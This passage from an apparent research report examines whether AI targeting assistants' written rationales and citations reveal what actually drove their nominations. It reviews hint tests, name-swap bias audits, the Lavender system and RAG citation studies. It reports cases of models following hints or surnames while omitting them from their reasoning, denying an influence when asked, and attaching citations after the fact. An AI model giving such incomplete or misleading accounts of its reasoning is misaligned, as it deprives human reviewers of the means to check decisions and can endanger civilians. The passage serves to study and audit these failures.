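| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question gave this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
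| Unethical | Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young suggests that training may have encouraged models to flag rule-breaking, whereas deferring to an expert or an earlier answer conflicts with training towards independent reasoning. A model's average can hide large differences between hints. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint 96.4 per cent of the time and the professor hint 24.2 per cent. The number of parameters a model used for each token did not predict how often it acknowledged hints, but newer models did so more often than older ones in both the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

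In 3,115 of the 29,880 runs with a written hint, or about one in ten, the answer switched and the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint. The share is higher when counting only runs where the answer switched.

DeepSeek R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment and 39 per cent in the Anthropic experiment. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The explicitness of the hints matters most for targeting. A tester who makes a cue conspicuous will probably get a higher rate, and a surname in a long prompt is much less conspicuous than a sentence that gives the answer.

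Models may also be more likely to acknowledge a cue that looks improper. Young describes a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An assistant would probably have no reason to treat a watch list in its own prompt as improper.

These rates all describe reasoning traces. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that final answers often leave out hints that the trace mentions.

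### Asking the model directly

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta gave 11 models questions with hints towards wrong answers. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 runs. This figure is not comparable with Young's, because it covers every run, including those in which the model ignored the hint and so had little reason to mention it.

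After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4 per cent of those runs the model confirmed seeing the hint, which Mehta interprets as evidence that models deliberately leave hints out. But the hint was still in the conversation, so the model may simply have found it once asked about hints. Mehta acknowledges that asking about hints may have inflated the figure.

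In 382 runs of the main experiment, the model chose the hinted answer and did not mention the hint. These are the cases closest to compound C, and Mehta classifies 317 of them as having denied the hint when asked. That is hard to reconcile with the 99.4 per cent, because only about 33 runs in the whole main experiment had neither a mention of the hint nor a later confirmation. The follow-up asked two questions at once, so in those 317 cases the model may have admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had any influence. If so, asking the model would have misled a reviewer in 83 per cent of the 382 cases.

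Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the share of runs that mentioned the hint only to 21.8 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. When instructed to check for hints and report them, the models mentioned the hint in every run of the main experiment and in 85 to 90 per cent of runs in a follow-up with more kinds of hint. But they also seemed to report hints in 68.2 per cent of 220 runs on questions that had none.

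That last figure may be too high. Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it would have counted "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint. The instruction may also have had other harmful effects. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent, and the share of runs that followed the hint rose from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. Mehta did not use matched questions for the two conditions, so the questions may explain some of the difference. A supplier who tells a targeting assistant to list everything that might have influenced it should check whether the instruction makes the nominations worse.

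### What counts as a mention

A reader, a word search or another model can judge whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways to test how much the choice of method matters.

The first classifier searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of cases. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the cases in which the search found nothing, which raised the rate to 82.6 per cent. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent. The 74.4 per cent figure is less reliable than the others, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82 per cent for the phrase search. This discrepancy does not affect the 12.9-point gap between the other two classifiers.

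Most of the disagreement came from hints that applied social pressure. For the professor hint, the phrase search with the panel accepted 97.3 per cent of the traces and Claude accepted 53.9 per cent. In 883 cases only the phrase search with the panel accepted the reasoning, and in 2 cases only Claude did. The classifiers were in effect testing for different things. If a trace notes that the professor favours C and then argues for C from the chemistry, a phrase search accepts it for mentioning the professor. Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion, and could reasonably conclude that the trace presents the chemistry as the reason.

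The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young does not claim that any one classifier is right and recommends reporting a range. A supplier that quotes a single faithfulness rate for a targeting assistant should therefore say how it decided what counted as a mention.

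The more lenient standard has some merit, because even a passing mention of the watch list would have given the reviewer of compound C something to question. But the reviewer would still not have known that the name determined the choice.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account has to leave things out, so a trace that omits a hint may still report other parts of the reasoning correctly.

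They first reproduced the usual result. On three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of switched answers. They then applied other tests to the same traces. The ellipsis test described earlier changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. Another test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed when it responded without writing a trace. For one of the small models, at least half of the traces that could undergo this test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

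Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, the figure reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Extra responses made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was hidden in tags or marked with black squares.

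The result suggests that Gemma can mention the professor, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads only one trace. If the chance of a mention were 13 per cent per trace for every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but a reviewer with one trace would miss the hint 87 per cent of the time. The model that judged the mentions was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the traces that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but that check did not cover the repeated sampling.

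Their last test measured a hint's direct effect on the answer separately from its effect through the model's written reasoning. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it. With the professor hint, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models, even though it never mentioned the professor. Macar and colleagues found much the same when they transplanted the openings of reasoning traces.

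Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that the omission alone does not show that the stated reasons are false. But if knowing about the omitted influence would have changed the decision to approve, the trace is inadequate for a reviewer, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava accept that a hint test usefully measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is what the reviewer of compound C needs to know.

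The omission may also have a simple cause. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a trace mentions anything at all. If training rewards accurate, fairly brief answers, a model has little reason to write down a cue it can use without doing so.

### When the reasoning has to be written down

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats a model's chain of thought as a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). On this view, the chain of thought should be most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

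METR identified a flaw in an earlier Anthropic test that used multiple-choice questions too hard for the model. If the model got a question wrong without a hint and right with one, the test counted it as having used the hint. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions without hints. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A hint test could have counted such lucky answers as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that played no part. Young's experiment is less exposed to this problem because its hints pointed to wrong answers and its settings limited random variation.

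METR used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers that are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed to solve in ten attempts. Its 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to an email that required the reader to solve a brainteaser and add four. For each clue, METR estimated how often the model could work out the answer without writing anything down.

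For clues that needed written reasoning, METR examined 21,272 runs and found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one used in the hint tests. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". A trace in which the model claims to multiply 8 by 2 because of a dream, then adds 7, passes because it shows the steps. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, the models did not reliably mention even complex clues.

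METR also gave the traces to another model, OpenAI's o3, without the prompts, and asked it to identify the runs that had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of those runs and 96.2 per cent of the runs without a clue, and did nearly as well on simple clues. This is the strongest evidence here that an imperfect trace can still show what influenced a model, but the conditions were favourable. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed models to use them. The runs without clues also used easier problems and different prompts, which could have helped the detector. If only one nomination in 100 rested on a hidden cue, a detector with these error rates would raise about four false alarms for every true one.

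METR limits the claim to complex behaviour. It expects that the trace may reveal nothing when the behaviour is simple, such as considering a protected characteristic when reading a CV. Matching a surname to a watch list is about as simple, so METR's results are encouraging for a nomination that requires the model to combine movements, calls and dates over several steps, but much less so for compound C.

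### From exam questions to nominations

The hints closely resemble cues found in targeting. An assistant may have nominated compound C earlier in the conversation, the analyst's prompt may mention that the commander suspects it, or the file may carry a years-old database label, as in accounts of the Minab strike. Hint tests show that current kinds of model can follow such cues and leave them out of their written reasons. Faithfulness was low for the earlier-answer hint under both of Young's main classifiers, so an assistant's own previous nomination deserves particular suspicion. The evidence on deference to authority is weaker because the classifiers disagreed sharply about it.

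These percentages do not carry over to targeting. A database label is some evidence about the target, unlike an exam hint, which is irrelevant to the subject of the question, and an assistant that has to cite its sources may mention the label more often. But an exam hint is a single sentence beside a short question and points to one answer. A nomination may rest on dozens of documents with several weak cues, any of which could change the choice without standing out in the trace. Exam questions also have correct answers, so it was clear when a hint had misled a model. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026 and are older than the Claude Opus 5.5 that marked the Minab school.

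An armed force could run its own hint test on invented nominations. It would ask the assistant to choose among six compounds, then ask again with one cue added in favour of a different compound, repeating both versions to allow for random variation. If the cue switched a third of the nominations, as the written hints did in Young's experiment, 60 cases would produce about 20 switches. If 14 of those 20 rationales mentioned the cue, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of mention would be about 48 to 85 per cent. A useful estimate would need several hundred cases for each kind of cue. The test would also cover only the cues that the testers thought to plant. Testers who had never heard of the watch list, for example, would have no reason to try a surname.

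## Unstated use of names, ethnicity, region and behaviour

A tester who suspects that surnames affect a model's decisions can easily check. The tester copies a set of files, changes only the surname in each copy and asks the model to decide on both versions. Where the decisions differ, the tester checks whether either rationale mentions the name or what it suggests about the person. This demographic swap is a counterfactual test, and it needs no planted hint because a personal file already contains a name.

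Economists used the method first. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with racially suggestive names and received substantially different numbers of replies depending on the name.

Suppose a model decides on 200 pairs of files. In 24 pairs it nominates only the version with a watch-list surname, and in 8 pairs only the other version. The effect of the name is:

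(24 − 8) / 200 = 8 percentage points

Random variation would also flip some decisions, but about equally often in each direction. A split as uneven as 24 to 8 would arise by chance less than once in 100 tests.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from information technology workers and varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They also told the models not to discriminate, which kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero in a simple set-up.

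The gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points when the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture. They always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models showed no gap when asked to write a short reason before answering, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of applicants. A targeting assistant might similarly pass a name-swap test on bare files and fail it once the prompt includes a commander's priorities.

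In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped and found no acknowledgement of race or gender in its written reasoning for any of them.

One of these résumés described a military IT specialist with about 20 years' experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model described the core skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it wrote that the applicant might not be in the top tier because of an outdated résumé format and mostly government experience. Both traces listed much the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently, and someone who read only one would have had no reason to object.

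The instruction not to discriminate may have made models less likely to mention race, since doing so would have revealed that they had disobeyed. A targeting assistant would probably have a similar instruction.

Deleting names may not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés. The network was at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse applicants. In a target file, a neighbourhood, a mosque or the dialect of an intercepted call could identify someone's community in the same way.

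The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in open models by shifting the internal numbers associated with race and gender to a neutral midpoint. The same adjustment, which they had derived from a separate set of examples, also reduced the college effect. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige. The adjustment requires access to a model's internals, which a military customer may not have.

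### Measuring every part of the file

A name swap tests only one cue, but Matton estimated how much each concept in a question, such as a person's job, wealth or behaviour, influenced the model's answer, and compared the results with the model's explanations. A second language model listed the concepts and rewrote the question with one of them changed or removed. The tested model answered each version 50 times.

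The first measure is a concept's causal effect, which compares the answers to the original question x with the answers to versions in which the concept C takes another value c′:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D( P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they are identical. A name swap that cut the chance of nominating compound C from 80 to 30 per cent would give a divergence of about 0.58. The second measure is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. A model's faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures, so a model scores well if its explanations often cite the concepts that influence its recommendations and seldom cite the others.

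On 30 deliberately ambiguous questions about pairs of people, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the sample was so small that the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Explanations from the two GPT models consistently mentioned what people were doing and left out who they were, regardless of which had influenced the answer. Claude's explanations showed no such clear pattern.

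One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. In a separate test of medical questions, one case concerned a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The results for each concept were:

| Question and model | Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake sale, GPT-4o | The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
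| Bake sale, GPT-4o | What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Patient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Patient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

If targeting assistants behaved like the GPT models, a rationale could include only a person's movements and phone calls even though the person's identity had determined the recommendation.

An explanation can also omit the detail that made a model refuse to answer. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose between the two men and cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the one who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of social class had apparently made it refuse. An assistant might likewise decline to recommend a compound because its file mentions religion, but tell the reviewer that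 the evidence was thin. Matton also tried a prompt that discouraged stereotypes, which did not make the explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less so.

### Searching for cues nobody suspected

These methods still depend on which features the tester, or the tester's software, varies. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unmentioned cues in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample files and proposes features that might sway a decision. It then writes two versions of many files, one with the feature and one without, and the tested model decides on both. The method flags a feature if the feature shifts decisions by more than chance would and the reasoning cites it in at most 30 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

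The search covered seven models and found gender and race effects of 3 to 5 percentage points, which Karvonen and Marks had already found by hand on the same résumés. It also found cues that researchers had not listed in advance, including Spanish fluency in hiring and a formal writing style in loan applications.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the first case, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

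To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain features without mentioning them. The search detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, but it can miss cues that the proposing model doesn't suggest.

A model may mention a cue, deny that it matters, and use it anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast speculated about applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, and in loan decisions it sometimes noted a person's heritage and called it irrelevant. The search counts this as a mention, so it drops the feature without establishing whether the denial was true. A reviewer who read the remark would at least know to test whether heritage affected the decision.

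### When swaps find nothing

By contrast, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) detected no difference between demographic groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Switching between rating files one at a time and ranking them against each other changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

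*The Audit Decides the Verdict* warns against treating the result as proof of fairness, because smaller effects or the effects of different cues could have gone undetected. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Finding no bias from surnames would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of dress, dialect or place of birth.

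The civilian results support only the conclusion that a name can change a model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons. They do not predict the size or direction of any such effect in targeting. Models that favour minority job applicants may be biased against minorities when they judge threats, or may show no preference.

### Judging threats

The nearest civilian equivalent is police dispatch, where a wrong priority can send armed officers to someone who has done nothing. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked them to assign each call one of five priority levels. The calls came in pairs, and in some pairs only one version mentioned a turban, hijab or kufi, or a Muslim name. The scenarios included a man who left a backpack at an underground station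 and a man with a backpack who stood near a monument for half an hour.

Religious appearance had larger effects than gender or race. The effects appeared mainly when the call left the seriousness of the incident unclear. In several scenarios the cue shifted the priority in the opposite direction to the stereotype. The effects also differed between English and Mandarin versions of the same calls, so a force that tests its assistant on English translations may not learn how the assistant treats the original reports.

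The experiment produced 19,800 answers, but many must be near-copies of one another because the researchers switched off random variation and used each of ten pairs of opening and closing phrases three times. The models gave only a priority level, with no reasons, so the study shows that the cue affected decisions but cannot show whether a rationale would have mentioned it.

Ambiguity matters for targeting because reviewers most need help with ambiguous files. A tank in a field would probably get the same label whoever owned the field, but a name could more easily change the label of a walled compound with a few visitors.

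Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested the effect of region in a simulated war. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played six anonymous nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. In each turn, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The scenario was identical except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Drinkall ran ten simulations for each model in each region, 90 in all.

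The choice of model mattered more than the region. Llama struck a purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. Region made no significant difference to how often the models struck civilian targets, but it did affect strikes on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. Drinkall concludes that signs of regional bias were "rarely significant".

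That is weak evidence that region doesn't matter. Results varied widely between simulations, and ten simulations per region could miss a sizeable difference, which is why Drinkall asks for more repetitions. The nations were also anonymous, so the simulations could not reveal a bias against a particular people. Drinkall left the models' written reasons for their actions to later research, so the study doesn't show whether the models mentioned the region when it influenced them.

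In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They replaced the names of countries with labels such as "Nation A", partly to protect sensitive information, so their results cannot show whether nationality affects a model's answers. Neither they nor Drinkall tested an assistant that an armed force has fielded, so their results do not show how Maven, or Claude working with it, would respond to a changed name.

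### Lavender

The best-known public account of software that rates people by their behaviour concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham published it in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender is not a language model and, as described, produces a score with no written reasons.

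According to the officers, Lavender used mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every person from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for similar features in everyone else. Abraham took his examples of such features from a book by the commander of the Israeli signals intelligence unit, which describes a machine much like Lavender. They included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not show which features Lavender used or how much weight each had.

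The system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and judged that the system had correctly identified a person's links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The officers said the errors included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

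After the check, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the system had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was legitimate under international law and the army's own directives. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the system's records.

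A force could use a language model to write reasons for each score from a system of this kind. If the language model received a person's file and score but not the features that had raised the score, it could only guess at the reasons. It might cite the WhatsApp group when the decisive feature was a shared nickname.

### Unlawful reasons and legitimate indicators

A rationale that omits the influence of a surname does a different kind of harm from one that omits a change of phone. Ethnicity, religion and family name are not grounds for attack, so a rationale that omits their influence hides an unlawful reason behind lawful ones. A full name that matches one on a watch list may justify checking whether they are the same person. Sharing only a surname with someone on the list is almost no evidence about the owner of compound C, and a reviewer who knew that the choice was based on it should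 refuse the nomination unless other evidence supported it.

Changing phones is different because it may be a real sign of membership in an armed group. Leaving it out stops the reviewer from judging how much it is worth. Suppose that 2 per cent of the adults in a district are fighters, and that 60 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians change phones every few months. The chance that a person who does so is a fighter is:

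(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A person who fits the indicator is ten times as likely to be a fighter as the average adult, but four out of five people who fit it are civilians. If fighting breaks out and half the civilians start changing phones because they lose them, share them or flee, only about 2 per cent of the people who fit the indicator are fighters, and it becomes almost worthless. One of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war. A reviewer in the district would know this and could discount the indicator, but only if the rationale mentioned the indicator.

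Models do omit legitimate factors from their explanations. In Matton's medical test, a patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude's recommendation more than her vital signs did. A doctor would want to know this, but Claude's explanations always left it out.

No software can sort every cue into biases and valid criteria. Arcuschin and colleagues leave users to make that judgement about the factors their method finds. Some behaviour, such as attending a particular mosque or speaking a particular dialect, is also a proxy for identity. A lawyer and an analyst would have to work together to examine each flagged feature.

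### Changing the owner's name

The analyst in the invented case can now run a fuller version of the name swap. The assistant might have responded to the match with the watch list, or to the ethnic or regional origin that the surname suggests, so the test needs more than one replacement. The analyst prepares four versions of the prompt, changes the name everywhere it appears in the reports about the owner, and runs each version 40 times. Suppose the results are:

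| Owner of compound C | Runs that nominate C |
|---|---|
| Original surname, on the watch list | 34 |
| Surname from the same community, not on the list | 12 |
| Surname from another community, not on the list | 11 |
| Unlisted surname, with the listed one moved to compound E | 7 |

The drop from 34 to 12 shows that the assistant's choice depended on the surname's match with the list. The results for the two unlisted surnames are nearly equal, so the community seems not to matter. If the unlisted surname from the same community had produced 33 nominations and the one from another community 11, the nominations would have depended on ethnicity or region. The analyst then searches the 34 rationales from the first version and finds that none mentions the name or the list.

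The analyst could also delete the watch list and keep the original surname. If the assistant still nominated C, the association would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps news reports in its training data about a militant with that name. In that case, removing the list from the prompt would not protect the family.

These 160 runs concern one compound and do not establish how often surnames decide nominations in general.

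## Whether cited reports are the ones the model used

The name swap shows that the surname influenced the choice of compound C, but it doesn't show whether the three cited reports did too. A reviewer will probably trust those reports more than the rest of the final justification, because each one exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Researchers have tested whether models rely on the sources they cite, but the experiments below use civilian material such as encyclopedia articles and news stories.

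An assistant with access to a large archive usually finds its reports through retrieval-augmented generation. Search software picks the passages that best match the analyst's question, numbers them and places them in the prompt. The model then writes an answer and puts a passage number after each sentence. It generates that number the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so the number is not a record of which passage it used.

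### Correct citations added as an afterthought

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the model relied on that passage to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites a passage in the prompt that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct. But the model may have drawn the answer from its training and then attached a matching passage, and a reader could not tell from the text whether it had.

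Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A model that post-rationalises by matching words could cite the nightlife passage, which contains "Berlin" but does not support the answer. Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting passages.

Models also make the opposite error, relying on a passage but misreading it and citing it for something it does not say. Inventing a source is a separate error, which a reviewer can catch by looking for the document.

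### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real search queries from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase adds no facts, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it.

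| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the first answer had not cited | 57% |
| Passage that the first answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper summarises this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 per cent of citations. But the test measured how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, so the share of ordinary citations added after the fact could be higher or lower. A model that always answered from memory but matched its citations carefully would pass the test. The rates also cover only the roughly two-thirds of runs in which the new answer repeated the original phrase. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited and call for tests of more models.

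*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

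When words were planted in a passage, the model cited that passage in 14.0 per cent of cases on search queries like those in the original study, 14.8 and 9.1 per cent on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9 per cent on questions about web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested the model without the planted words, which the original study had not done. It then almost never cited the same passage for the sentence in question, so the planted words explain nearly all of these citations.

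Khan and Bhuyan counted every run, including those in which the phrase did not reappear. Wallat and colleagues' counting method would probably raise Khan and Bhuyan's 14 per cent to only about 20, so most of the gap between 14 and 57 per cent must have other causes, such as the choice of model. Command R+ drafts its answer without citations and then writes a version with them, which may encourage it to add citations as afterthoughts.

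The test result could also mean that the model is following instructions, since it has to answer from the passages and the planted words are in the passage it cites. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explains the result. They conclude that, in their setting, a citation shows where a reader can find an answer's words, not where the answer came from.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based on correct answers and not on citations. None cited its sources measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The experiment could have missed changes smaller than about 7 percentage points, and the agents had to work from fixed passages instead of searching for their own.

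Experiments inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggest how a model's citations can differ from the sources it used. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked each question once with a helpful passage and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal numbers from one run into the other to see which ones made the model add or drop the citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the numbers at the word "Uganda" had a strong effect, apparently because they indicated that the passage had mentioned the same name. The numbers at the answer had less effect than the researchers had expected.

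Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may match names to decide whether to cite a source, in parallel with working out the answer. When they amplified the components involved in citing by 20 per cent, the model supplied more than 90 per cent of the missing citations and its answers hardly changed. An assistant that worked this way might cite a report because the report names compound C, whether or not it affected the nomination. But the evidence comes from one small model answering short factual questions.

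### What the ALCE benchmark measures

Many published citation scores measure only correctness. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known benchmark, ALCE, which has 1,000 questions from each of three collections and scores answers for fluency, accuracy and citation quality. To score citations, it uses a separate model that judges whether one text implies another. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision falls when an answer cites irrelevant passages or attaches citations to unsupported sentences.

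This automatic judge agreed with human judges on about 85 per cent of recall and 78 per cent of precision decisions. But ALCE does not measure whether a model used the passages it cites, as one of Gao and colleagues' comparisons shows. They had ChatGPT answer questions without any passages, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one collection, those citations had a recall of 26.7 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent when ChatGPT had the passages in its prompt. Passages the model had never received therefore fully supported more than a quarter of the sentences.

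In a test reported in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), researchers removed the citations from answers by Llama-3.1-70B and had a smaller model, Granite, add new ones. Granite's citations scored 59.8 on a combined measure of recall and precision, compared with 59.7 for Llama's own. Granite had no access to the calculation behind Llama's answers, so it could only look for passages that fitted them. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), newer metrics check support claim by claim or compare citations with a reference list. These measure correctness in more detail, but they also do not test whether the model relied on the passages it cited.

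### Removing passages to find what mattered

Testing reliance means changing what the model receives. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that cause the model to write it. Their method looks for the causes by removing parts of the prompt at random. It works as follows:

1. Split the documents into passages, usually single sentences.
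2. Remove a random half or so of them and record the probability that the model would still give the same answer.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, typically 32 in all.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which passages were present.

If f is the probability of the original answer, the formula is:

ln(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of passages, and vᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the passage's estimated contribution, and b is a constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer. A sum fits log-odds better than a probability because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure pushes small weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few passages matter for any statement. With this assumption, 32 selections can be enough even for a 98-sentence document.

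In tests on two small models, the method, using 32 selections, identified influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time. It also identified malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time, though some of those test sets had only about 20 examples. The extra runs take about 32 times as much computation as the original answer, but they can run at the same time, and a force could limit them to nominations that reach a lawyer.

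### The calculation for compound C

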